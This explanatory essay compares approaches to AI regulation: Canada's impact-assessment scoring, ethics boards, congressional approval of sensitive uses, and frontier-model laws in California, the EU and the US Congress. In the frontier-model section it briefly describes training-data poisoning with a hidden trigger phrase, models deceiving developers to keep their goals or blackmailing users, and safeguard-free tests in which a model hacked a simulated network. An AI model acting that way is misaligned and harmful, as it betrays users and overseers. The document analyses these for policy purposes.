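Every deployer covered by Article 27 must answer the same questions. Another approach is to sort applications into tiers and set stricter requirements for the higher ones. *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, a February 2026 article in *IEEE Spectrum*, proposed such tiers, and Canada's federal government already uses a version of them for its own decisions.

According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies to about 97 federal institutions that use a system to make or support decisions affecting people's rights, privileges or interests, even if an official makes the final decision. It covers software that screens CVs for a federal job and pilot projects whose results affect real people. It does not cover drafting a document or running a test on sample data. It also excludes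 the Canada Revenue Agency, the armed forces and national security systems.

Suppose a department plans a system to triage disability benefit claims. The system reads each claim and estimates how complicated it is. Simple claims go to a queue for quick payment, and the others go to an investigation queue, where they may wait for months. The rules apply to this system because it uses criteria learned from past claims. They would not apply if it sorted claims only by age and province, under criteria set by law.

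The department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which supports the cabinet committee that oversees how the government is run. According to the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, 65 of the scored questions measure risk and 41 measure what the department has done to manage it.

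| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Reducing risk (data quality, fair procedure, privacy) | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The points from the risk questions add up to the raw score. The department may deduct 15 per cent from the raw score only if it earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points. The result, as a percentage of 169, puts the system at one of four levels.

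Each level has its own requirements. The table lists those for expert review, human involvement and approval in the April 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Level | Score | Expert reviewers | Final decision | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | None | The system may decide alone | None |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one | The system may decide alone | None |
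| III: high | 51–75% | At least one | A person must decide | The department's deputy head |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | At least two | A person must decide | The Treasury Board |

A department could publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. Some duties apply at every level, including testing, monitoring, consulting the department's lawyers and telling people how to challenge a decision.

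### What a single point can change

A raw score of 95 would be 56 per cent of 169, which would put the triage system at Level III before any deduction. The threshold for mitigation is 80 per cent of 77, or 61.6 points.

The department's 61 mitigation points are just short of the number needed to lower the score of 95, so the system stays at Level III. At that level, a person has to make the final decision on each claim, and the deputy head, the department's most senior official, has to approve the launch.

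With 62 points, the department may deduct 15 per cent of 95, or 14.25. The score falls to 80.75, or 48 per cent, and the system drops to Level II. It still needs one expert reviewer, but a person doesn't have to make the final decision on a claim, and the deputy head no longer has to sign. Staff must still have documentation about the system, but the directive no longer requires them to complete a training course on it.

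A single point made this difference, and it could have come from any of the 41 questions. Perhaps the department consulted one more group, or improved the way it strips names from its records. Better privacy is welcome, but it doesn't help a claimant whose straightforward case has been put in the slow queue by mistake, and the department no longer has to involve a person who might have noticed the mistake.

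The rule also creates strange incentives. A department with 40 mitigation points gains nothing in its score from the next 21, and once it has 62 it gains nothing from the last 15. A system that earns the deduction moves from Level III to Level II only if its raw score is between 51 and roughly 59 per cent. One with a raw score of 110 points, or 65 per cent, stays at Level III even with perfect mitigation.

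The design has some merit. The high bar stops a department from lowering a system's level with a few easy measures, and the limit of 15 per cent keeps the most dangerous systems near the top of the scale. Any scheme with levels will put some nearly identical systems on opposite sides of a line, and a deduction that grew gradually with each safeguard would only move that line. But the department could avoid letting the same deduction decide whether a person looks at the claim. If that requirement depended on the raw score, good privacy practice could still reduce paperwork somewhat, and the claimant would keep her human decision-maker.

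Another problem with adding up the points is that a very severe effect in one area can still produce only a moderate total. The impact questions cover people's rights, health and economic interests, and whether the harm can be reversed. A system that scored the maximum of 52 points on these questions and nothing elsewhere would reach only 31 per cent, which is Level II. No real system would score this way, but the example shows how much weight the other areas carry, since the data questions alone are worth more than the impact questions.

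European advice on the same kind of assessment doesn't use a total score. Mantelero (2026) wrote *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* to help EU-funded researchers combine an ethics assessment with one of fundamental rights. It isn't official guidance and creates no obligations. According to Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, the method rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right separately, without numerical scores or averaging across rights. Minor threats to other rights therefore don't obscure a grave threat to one. But different assessors may find it harder to reach the same result than with Canada's method, where anyone with the answers can check the total.

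### When nobody knows the answer

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments that cannot answer a question to "select the lowest score option". This is cautious for the mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it isn't sure it has. But on the risk questions, it makes a system look safer when the department doesn't know the answer.

The triage system has a raw score of 95 and only 61 mitigation points. The department might not know how long a wrongly delayed claim takes to put right, or how well the system works for people with several disabilities. If the true answers to these and similar questions are worth 11 points, the instruction lowers the score to 84. That is just under 50 per cent, so the system is placed at Level II even though the department has done nothing to protect claimants.

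The instruction makes more sense at the start of a project, when a team can't answer many of the questions and would otherwise have to guess. The second assessment, just before launch, should replace those blanks with facts. The expert reviewer is another safeguard. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) asks reviewers to check the answers against the evidence first, and to continue only after the department has dealt with any discrepancy.

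That check does not cover systems wrongly placed at Level I. A system with a true score of 45 points, or 27 per cent, belongs at Level II and needs an expert reviewer. If unknown answers lower its score by three points, to 42, or 25 per cent, it falls to Level I, where no reviewer would catch the error. The opposite instruction, to choose the highest-scoring answer to a risk question when in doubt, would give departments a reason to find the true answer. It would also send some harmless projects to needless reviews until their teams found it.

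### Reviewers who work for the deployer

In all of these schemes, the deployer or provider does much of the reviewing itself. A company's review board consists largely of its own staff. A European council assesses its own system, and a Canadian department fills in the questionnaire itself and chooses the expert who checks it. Critics object that such reviewers will approve whatever the organisation wants.

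A reviewer can lean towards approval without being dishonest. By the time the triage system reaches review, the department may have spent two years and most of its budget on it, and the minister may have announced a launch date. A reviewer who hopes for a career in the department, or for another contract, will immediately feel the consequences of rejecting the system. The claimants who would be harmed by its approval are strangers to the reviewer, and some of them will never know they were harmed.

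*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) compares internal and external boards for companies that build advanced AI. Members of an internal board can more easily get information and understand how the company works, but management can disband the board at any time, and members have little protection if they recommend something unwelcome. An external board is more independent but may take longer to understand the company. Neither has both advantages in full, so the usual remedies add something from outside to a review that insiders have prepared.

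One remedy is to bring in outside members. Canada's guide to peer review advises departments to choose experts from elsewhere and warns them against reviewing each other's projects. Reviewers must disclose conflicts of interest, which can include the fee for the review. The guide also recommends involving people from affected groups where possible. The department still picks the reviewer and writes the terms of the job.

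Companies may also fail to consult their outside reviewers. Axon, the company that makes Tasers, had an ethics board with eleven outside members. In 2022 it announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without asking the board first, and nine of the eleven resigned. Resigning drew attention to the plan, but it was about the only power they had, and they could use it only once. Google closed its external advisory council a week after announcing it, following protests over some of the appointees.

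Schuett and colleagues suggest several protections for board members. A separate committee could choose the first members, who would then choose their successors. The company should not be able to remove a member because it dislikes a decision. These protections would have helped the members of Axon's board speak freely, but they would not have made Axon submit the drones for review. That would have required a rule about what triggers a review.

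Publishing the assessment is an easier remedy. Canadian departments must publish the final version, so a journalist or a disability charity can ask why the triage system has a Level II score. They must also publish either the expert's review or a plain-language summary, which they write in consultation with the reviewer. Departments can reject the reviewer's recommendations if they give a reason, and they only have to consider publishing that reply. The public might therefore see only a mild summary of a critical review. In the EU, Article 27 requires the deployer to send the result to an authority but does not itself require the deployer to publish it.

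The strongest remedy is a power to veto. Schuett and colleagues wrote in 2023 that Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, was the only ethics board able to make binding decisions. This seems to conflict with the interviews, in which five boards could stop a project. The difference is that Meta has a legally enforceable contract with an outside body, while the health and finance boards can refuse a project because their employers let them, and those employers could change their minds.

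Even Meta's arrangement has limits. Meta funds the trust that pays for the board and appointed the trustees. If Meta ignored a ruling, a contract could at most require it to pay damages. The board can make binding decisions about what people post, but not about whether Meta should release an AI product.

Canada's expert reviewer cannot veto a project at any level. Only the deputy head at Level III and the Treasury Board at Level IV can refuse one, but the deputy head runs the department that wants the system, and the Treasury Board consists of ministers in the same government. At Levels I and II, nobody outside the project has to approve it.

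A veto also changes what happens when reviewers cannot agree. A split board lets a launch go ahead if blocking it takes a large majority, but stops the launch if approving it takes that same majority. When reviewers have real power, this default can matter as much as their independence.

### Asking a legislature first

O'Keefe would require approval for sensitive uses of AI from a body that the deploying agency does not control. Under his proposal, the US Congress would name certain "Protected Use Cases" and prohibit the executive branch from using AI for them by default. He suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military operations inside the country as candidates. A president who wanted to use AI for one of these purposes would have to ask Congress to pass a law permitting that particular deployment.

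The request would describe the system, its safeguards and test results, who could operate it and what they could do with it. After negotiation, Congress could approve the request with conditions, such as regular reports or an expiry date. It could also approve security fixes in advance but prohibit extending the system to riskier uses. Officials who wilfully broke the ban, and suppliers who wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. Agencies could still develop and test systems without permission, since otherwise they would have nothing to show Congress.

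O'Keefe's argument starts from the role government employees play in restraining a president. Soldiers and civil servants have consciences and reputations, and they can go to prison for breaking the law, so they may refuse an improper order or tell someone about it. An AI system built to obey would do neither, and a single system might eventually do the work of a whole department. The Senate already confirms the people who run departments, and O'Keefe thinks the design of a system that does most of a department's work deserves similar attention.

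He also argues for approving systems one at a time rather than relying on a general law. Legislators cannot foresee every choice that goes into a system, and a clever system may find gaps in whatever rules they write. They can more easily judge a particular proposal with test results in front of them, much as senators judge a nominee without first defining good character.

O'Keefe accepts the objection that congressional gridlock could deprive the government of useful tools. He would give Congress its own office of AI experts, with separate staff for the majority and minority parties, so that legislators do not have to rely on the executive branch for information. The office would help legislators understand a proposal but would not make them vote on it, and he concedes that extra resources are unlikely to wake Congress from its "current slumber".

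If Congress deadlocked, an American agency would have to keep using people for the task, whereas a European council that files its assessment and hears nothing can go ahead. Holding the system back is reasonable if it would select political opponents, but does serious harm if it would have found missing children sooner. Congress is also independent of the agency but not necessarily of the president, whose party may control both houses and approve whatever he sends.

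Congress could not review every application before it is used. O'Keefe keeps the list of applications it would review short and leaves off the work of many agencies. Congress would probably never review a system that sorted disability claims, for example, so claimants would depend on whatever review the agency itself had to carry out.

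## The view that the most capable models, or the companies that build them, need rules of their own

People who want rules for the most capable models, often called *frontier* models, argue that some dangers arise during training, and that a review of the application is unlikely to find them. For example, a department that reviews its claims system before launch can test it on old cases and ask whom it might harm. But the department probably bought the underlying model from a developer and did not see how the developer trained it. Most people who want these rules also accept laws against fraud and extra safeguards for hiring tools, but they think those measures leave a gap.

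### Faults that arise in training

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe an attack in which someone plants messages in a model's training data so that the model malfunctions when a particular event occurs later. Suppose the planted text teaches a model to favour any CV that contains a certain odd phrase. An employer tests a ranking tool built on that model on 1,000 past applications and finds nothing wrong, because none of them contains the phrase. Every other employer with a tool built on the model gets the same result. They may all have reviewed their tools conscientiously, but the fault will not show until an applicant uses the phrase.

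A more serious worry is that the model itself might deceive people. Some experiments suggest that a model may mislead its developer during training to keep its existing goals, although researchers dispute how well these experiments predict behaviour elsewhere. Users could do little about such a model, and it might deceive them. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a rule on users makes little sense when the danger is that a system will blackmail or defraud its user.

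The same reasoning applies to a model's capabilities. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that a model acquires its capabilities in training and that every system built on it inherits them. For example, whether a model can generate sexual images of children depends on its training data and the safety training its developer gave it. An official reviewing a shop's chatbot would have no reason to look for that ability.

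The developer may not find the fault either. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a model's capabilities are hardest to establish during training. But the developer, unlike the employer, has the training data and the unfinished versions of the model, and can retrain the model if something is wrong.

### Supervising a few companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier, and that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A single system might serve hundreds of millions of people. A regulator can inspect ten companies but not every business that uses a chatbot.

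This advantage belongs mainly to the countries where the developers are based. Schwab and colleagues write that other governments have to deal with models built by foreign companies they can neither license nor tax. They cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who concludes that these governments should concentrate on how people deploy AI. The European Union can attempt more than most because its very large market gives it some influence over foreign developers.

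### Misuse too severe to punish afterwards

On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, published tests of three OpenAI models on a simulated company network. The network's designers had not deliberately left a way in, according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke in without human help in all 12 attempts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated technical problem stopped its twelfth run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

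The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could break into a real company with the version OpenAI sells.

Testing a model without safeguards shows what it could do if someone stole it or bypassed its safeguards. OpenAI's figures suggest that the safeguards help but do not stop every attempt. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still succeeded. OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky, so a successful request does not necessarily lead to a successful attack.

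The limits of punishment matter most for an attack on this scale. If hackers shut down a region's hospitals for a week, patients may die, and the hackers may live in a country that won't extradite them. Supporters of rules on models conclude that the law should apply to the last identifiable party who can still prevent the attack, which they think is often the developer for this kind of misuse.

### When a model cannot be recalled

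A developer that finds a flaw in a model on its own servers can correct or withdraw the model. The US Commerce Department's brief suspension of Anthropic's newest models relied on this kind of control. A developer that has published an open-weight model can release a corrected version, but it can't delete the copies other people have downloaded.

Both sides of the debate rely on the fact that an open-weight model cannot be recalled once it is published. Supporters of regulation see the days before publication as the last chance to check a model. Howard argues that a law demanding a guarantee of safety would in effect ban open-weight release. Permanence also has benefits. If a hospital runs an open-weight model on its own computers, neither the developer nor a foreign government can switch it off.

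These positions conflict less if the law requires a test before publication but not a guarantee of safety. If the test shows that a new model helps attackers little more than models already in circulation, publishing it adds little danger, and it matters less that nobody can recall it. If the test shows that the model can do what GPT-6.2 Astra did, publishing it would be an irreversible mistake. The fact that a published model can't be recalled is therefore a strong reason to test it first, but a reason to withhold it only if the test finds a grave danger.

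### California's vetoed bill

SB 1047, the California bill that Howard and Ng attacked, was the most prominent American attempt to regulate models directly. Its first version applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or basic calculations. Critics objected that this threshold would cover many ordinary models as computing became cheaper, so legislators added the condition that training cost more than $100 million.

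The bill would mainly have required the developer of such a model to submit a safety plan explaining how it would test for and reduce the risk of the extreme harms the bill addressed, and to take reasonable care to prevent those harms. If the developer's failure to take such care led to one of them, the state's attorney general could have sought damages. The developer would also have had to be able to shut down the copies it controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded, which it would have had no way to shut down.

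Explaining his veto, Governor Newsom wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

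These objections call for different laws. Someone worried about small, dangerous models would extend the bill to more developers, while someone worried about high-risk settings would write rules for applications instead. Under those rules, a small model with a dangerous ability could still reach the public untested.

### The EU's duties on models

The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give businesses that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training material. Some of this helps with the review of AI applications, since an employer can better examine a ranking tool if it knows the limits of the model the tool is built on. Providers that publish a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to keep the documentation or inform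 other businesses.

That exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Their providers must also:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce serious risks at the European level
- report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft and tampering

As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The provider can argue that its model does not belong there despite exceeding this threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on other evidence, such as how many people use it.

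A provider doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model itself, order changes and, if necessary, restrict the model or take it off the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers work best against a model on its provider's servers, because the Commission cannot recall copies of an open-weight model.

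### How many jurisdictions regulate models

Few governments have followed the EU. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer of their own. They looked for provisions on assessing serious risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous conduct or capabilities, and reporting incidents. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction in the survey outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

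The prohibitions addressed what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do. Most of these governments have therefore ended up closer to rules on use, whether or not they intended to. This is little evidence of which approach works better, since a government with no frontier developer may regulate its own banks and employers simply because it can reach them. The survey also left out the United States and China, and its figures come from a working draft and stop at 30 July 2026. Some of the gaps may close, since Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on providers in the sample.

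### Is computing power a good trigger?

California and the EU both chose a compute threshold because nobody can directly measure how dangerous a model is. They use the amount of calculation in training as a proxy, assuming that larger training runs produce more capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this proxy has stopped working, though they don't object to proxies in general, which the law uses all the time.

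In September 2024, the month of Newsom's veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a question at length before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. A Microsoft paper, which may be wrong, put o1-mini at about 100 billion parameters. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute by multiplying the parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, and then by six. If OpenAI used 15 trillion tokens, a figure chosen here only for illustration, the calculation is:

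6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

That is less than a tenth of California's threshold and just under the EU's. The rule of thumb leaves out the later training that taught the model to reason, but that training would have had to use about ten times as much computing as everything before it to bring the total to California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

Training compute also doesn't reflect capabilities gained after training. A model like o1 gives better answers when it runs longer on each question. A developer can also have hundreds of small models work on parts of a problem at once, and the group may be more dangerous than a large model that the law covers.

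Legislators must also decide which operations count toward the threshold. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 2 × 10²⁵ to generate training data for it with an older model. The model falls under the rule only if the law counts both, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. Failed training runs and any learning that continues after release raise the same question. Two states could count differently, so that the same model is covered in one and not in the other, and a developer near the threshold would have a reason to arrange its training to stay below it.

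Supporters can reply that the threshold only has to identify models worth testing, not models that are dangerous. If a harmless model is above the threshold, its developer must have it evaluated and may face some delay. Dangerous models below the threshold are the bigger problem. The Commission's power to designate them helps only if somebody notices them in time.

A law could avoid the proxy by naming the dangerous abilities themselves, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan see a serious flaw in using such abilities as the trigger, because a company that came under the law only when somebody found one would have a reason not to look for them.

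### Copies that spread anyway

Howard's objection that determined governments will steal a model or train their own remains strong even if the threshold is perfect. Other developers will probably match a model's abilities eventually, and one of them may publish its weights, in which case a rule can only delay access to those abilities.

The value of that time depends on how people use it. Suppose a developer keeps a model that can break into company networks on its own servers, and an open-weight model with the same ability appears nine months later. The rule will have prevented a good deal of harm if banks and hospitals used those nine months to repair their systems, but otherwise it will mostly have postponed that harm. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five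 hours* (Constantin, 2026).

Ball and Ramakrishnan also favour investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure if dangerous abilities become common, and they expect the best models to help defend it. They are much more doubtful about strict limits on who may own or use a powerful model, because such limits would threaten personal liberty and might not work for long without cooperation between governments.

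### Is publishing a model protected speech?

In the United States, a law against publishing a model's weights could also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. The closest precedents concern computer code. In the 1990s, export rules required the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to obtain a licence before publishing an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, treating his source code as expression and the licence as a *prior restraint*, a restriction on speech before publication, which American courts rarely allow. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

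A model's weights are less obviously speech than source code is. Programmers read source code to learn how someone solved a problem. Researchers study weights, but nobody can read billions of parameters in that way. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the order targeted what the program did, not the ideas it expressed. By that reasoning, courts might uphold a narrow ban on publishing a model that could help someone build a weapon.

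None of these cases involved a model, so they are an uncertain guide, but they suggest that the type of rule will matter. A requirement to get a licence before publishing weights is the most open to legal challenge. A duty to test a model or guard it against theft is less so, because the developer remains free to publish. Laws that make companies publish safety plans raise a separate question, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to compel speech.

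### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would keep special rules for frontier AI but apply them to the companies that build it. In their sample statute, the rules cover any person or company that spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration, and legislators could choose another amount, count only spending on computing, or add a test based on a model's training.

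The main practical attraction of basing rules on a company's spending is that legislators can follow it more easily than changes in how the company trains models. The list of companies at the frontier also changes more slowly than the list of their models. Start-ups would be exempt if the threshold were high enough. A large company might try to divide its spending among subsidiaries, but this would be hard to hide with so few companies involved, and banking and labour law already have ways of treating related companies as one.

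Ball and Ramakrishnan support their proposal by comparing banks with drugs. American regulators approve individual drugs, which take years to develop, and nothing the manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory usually makes it more dangerous. A bank's products depend on how the bank behaves every day, and a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. This is one reason many banking rules apply to the bank itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier developer is more like a bank, because it keeps changing its models and has to keep defending them against new attacks.

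The comparison works well for a model that runs on the developer's servers. An open-weight model is more like the drug in at least one respect, because the developer loses control of it on release. Supervising the company can then help only if it happens before release, when a review of the model would also take place.

Some of the risks Ball and Ramakrishnan describe do not come from any single model. A developer might guard a training method so poorly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own powerful models. It might also hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent such failures. In another of their examples, a developer has one model that can carry out complicated tasks but lacks information on making biological weapons, and a weaker model that has this information. Each might pass a safety test, but the two could be dangerous together. If a rule required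 only separate tests of each model, this danger would go undetected, whereas a supervisor responsible for the whole company might notice it.

Rules on companies also avoid the question of what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust existing models and combine them with other software. If each new model requires a report, the law has to say which adjustments create one. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the company report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it has found, and disclose between reports any decision likely to increase capabilities substantially. They accept that someone still has to decide what "substantially" means, but under their approach a mistake affects one report and does not take the company outside the law altogether.

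### What a spending threshold misses

A spending threshold would miss a small company with a dangerous model. Suppose a start-up spends $30 million adapting an open-weight model for research on viruses, and the adapted model can guide an amateur through steps that used to require an expert. The rules would not apply to the start-up, because its spending is 3 per cent of the threshold.

This gap will grow if the cost of a given ability falls. If it halved every year, a model that costs $1 billion to build today would cost $125 million in three years, and many more companies could build one while remaining exempt. The law would still cover the companies at the frontier, but exempt companies' models would also have the ability that first worried legislators.

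Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for the systems behind the frontier. They suggest that a second set of company rules might work if only a manageable number of smaller firms had the dangerous ability, but they do not expect that situation to last. Their proposal is a plan for learning about new dangers where they are likely to appear first. Controlling those dangers once the technology has spread would also require rules on particular models or uses.

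### State laws that combine triggers

The American states that have passed frontier laws base their rules on both the model and the company. California's SB 53, the 2025 successor to SB 1047, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They have to report critical safety incidents and publish certain information when they release such a model. Stricter duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

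The table applies four tests to imaginary developers. It assumes that all of them offer their models in both California and the EU.

| Developer | EU systemic-risk presumption (over 10²⁵) | SB 53's basic duties (over 10²⁶) | SB 53's stricter duties (also over $500m revenue) | Ball and Ramakrishnan's example (over $1bn spending) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established AI company: 3 × 10²⁶ operations, $20bn revenue, $15bn spending | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
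| Start-up with no sales: 2 × 10²⁶ operations, no revenue, $2bn spending | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Large software company: 4 × 10²⁵ operations, $50bn revenue, $1.2bn spending | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Small virus-research company: 10²⁴ operations, $20m revenue, $30m spending | No | No | No | No |

California's revenue test exempts a start-up that has raised billions from investors but sold nothing, even if it has trained one of the largest models in the world. A test based on spending would cover it. None of the four tests covers the virus-research company. The Commission could still designate that company's model, but only if the model counted as general-purpose.

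New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold for its main duties and gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor can find out whether a company follows its published safety plan, which readers of the plan cannot. These laws rely on disclosure, reporting and audits, and do not require state permission before a developer releases a model.

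### Three bills in Congress

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the three main bills on frontier AI before the US Congress in December 2026 would all let the federal government block a dangerous model. They would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place.

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill. That version covered developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026) and gave larger developers more duties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Licensed outside organisations would have assessed the safety practices of "very large" developers (*The FRONTIER Act*, July text, 2026). The bill would also have overridden the California, New York and Illinois laws (commentary,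 *Congress moves at tech pace*). Representative Lori Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws, but Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original with her, has not formally joined it.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of its three sponsors, called its protections "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

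| Bill | Main target | Who evaluates | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Developers of frontier models, with duties that depended on size in the July version | Independent organisations | The government can block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR | Each advanced model | Independent organisations | The developer needs approval before release |
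| SAFE AI | Frontier models, and how fast a company develops them | Government evaluators inside the company | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release |

As with review boards, the default matters when evaluators can't agree on whether a new model is dangerous. MONITOR would make the developer wait for approval, while FRONTIER would let the developer go ahead unless an official intervened. That official would have no binding safety standard to cite.

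SAFE AI covers more than the other two. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. This matters because a company might never release its most powerful model. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer using one privately to trade on financial markets, and a rule triggered by release would not cover that. The draft would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The emergency power to halt a model would apply almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

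Even companies that call for regulation may resist giving the government a strong power to block models. A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the government would have had to show a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent before it could stop a model. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this might make it harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is now. Some federal control already exists without a new statute. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR's licences as in effect a formal version of the Trump administration's current approach.

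If Congress does not pass the bills before its term ends in early January, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of the next Congress, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They would still need at least four Republican votes in the Senate, because it takes 60 to end a filibuster, a delaying tactic that can stop most bills there. So far, SAFE AI is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah.

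## Whether AI is like a knife: how the law treats other tools with good and bad uses

A kitchen knife can be used to chop onions or to kill someone. The law punishes the killer and lets shops sell knives. On this reasoning, the law should punish people who misuse AI, not regulate the models. Perault makes the same argument with a hammer, and Ng with an electric motor.

The comparison makes the moral claim that tools are neutral and their users are responsible for any harm. It also makes the legal claim that the law therefore does not restrict such tools. A legislature could agree that knives are morally neutral and still decide that some are too dangerous to sell, so the legal claim needs its own evidence. It is also easier to check than the moral claim, because anyone can look up the law on knives.

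### What British law does about knives

Threatening someone with a knife is a crime in Britain, but the government's guidance, *Selling, buying and carrying knives and weapons*, also lists many rules that apply before anyone threatens or hurts anybody. An adult who carries a knife in public usually needs a good reason, such as work or religion, and without one can go to prison for up to four years. The main exception is a folding pocketknife that doesn't lock and has a cutting edge of three inches or less. Shops may not sell most knives to anyone under 18, although in Scotland 16- and 17-year-olds can buy cutlery and kitchen knives.

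These rules cover ordinary kitchen knives. The rule on carrying a knife resembles a rule on AI applications because it depends on where someone has the knife and why. A chef may carry a knife to work but would be arrested for carrying the same knife outside a nightclub.

Britain also bans more than twenty designs of knife and other weapon. With some exemptions, owning one is a crime even if it is kept at home. The list includes push daggers, blades disguised as combs or lipsticks, and flick knives, which a 1959 Act banned from sale.

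Two recent bans in England and Wales define weapons by their design. "Zombie-style" knives and machetes became illegal on 24 September 2024. They have a pointed blade over eight inches long with a plain cutting edge, and at least one other listed feature, such as serrations, spikes or more than one hole. Owners handed in 47,795 weapons under the surrender scheme, according to the UK Parliament's *Publication of data on the 'zombie-style' knives and 'zombie-style' machetes* (2025). A ban on "ninja swords" followed on 1 August 2025. These have straight blades of 14 to 24 inches and a particular kind of angled point.

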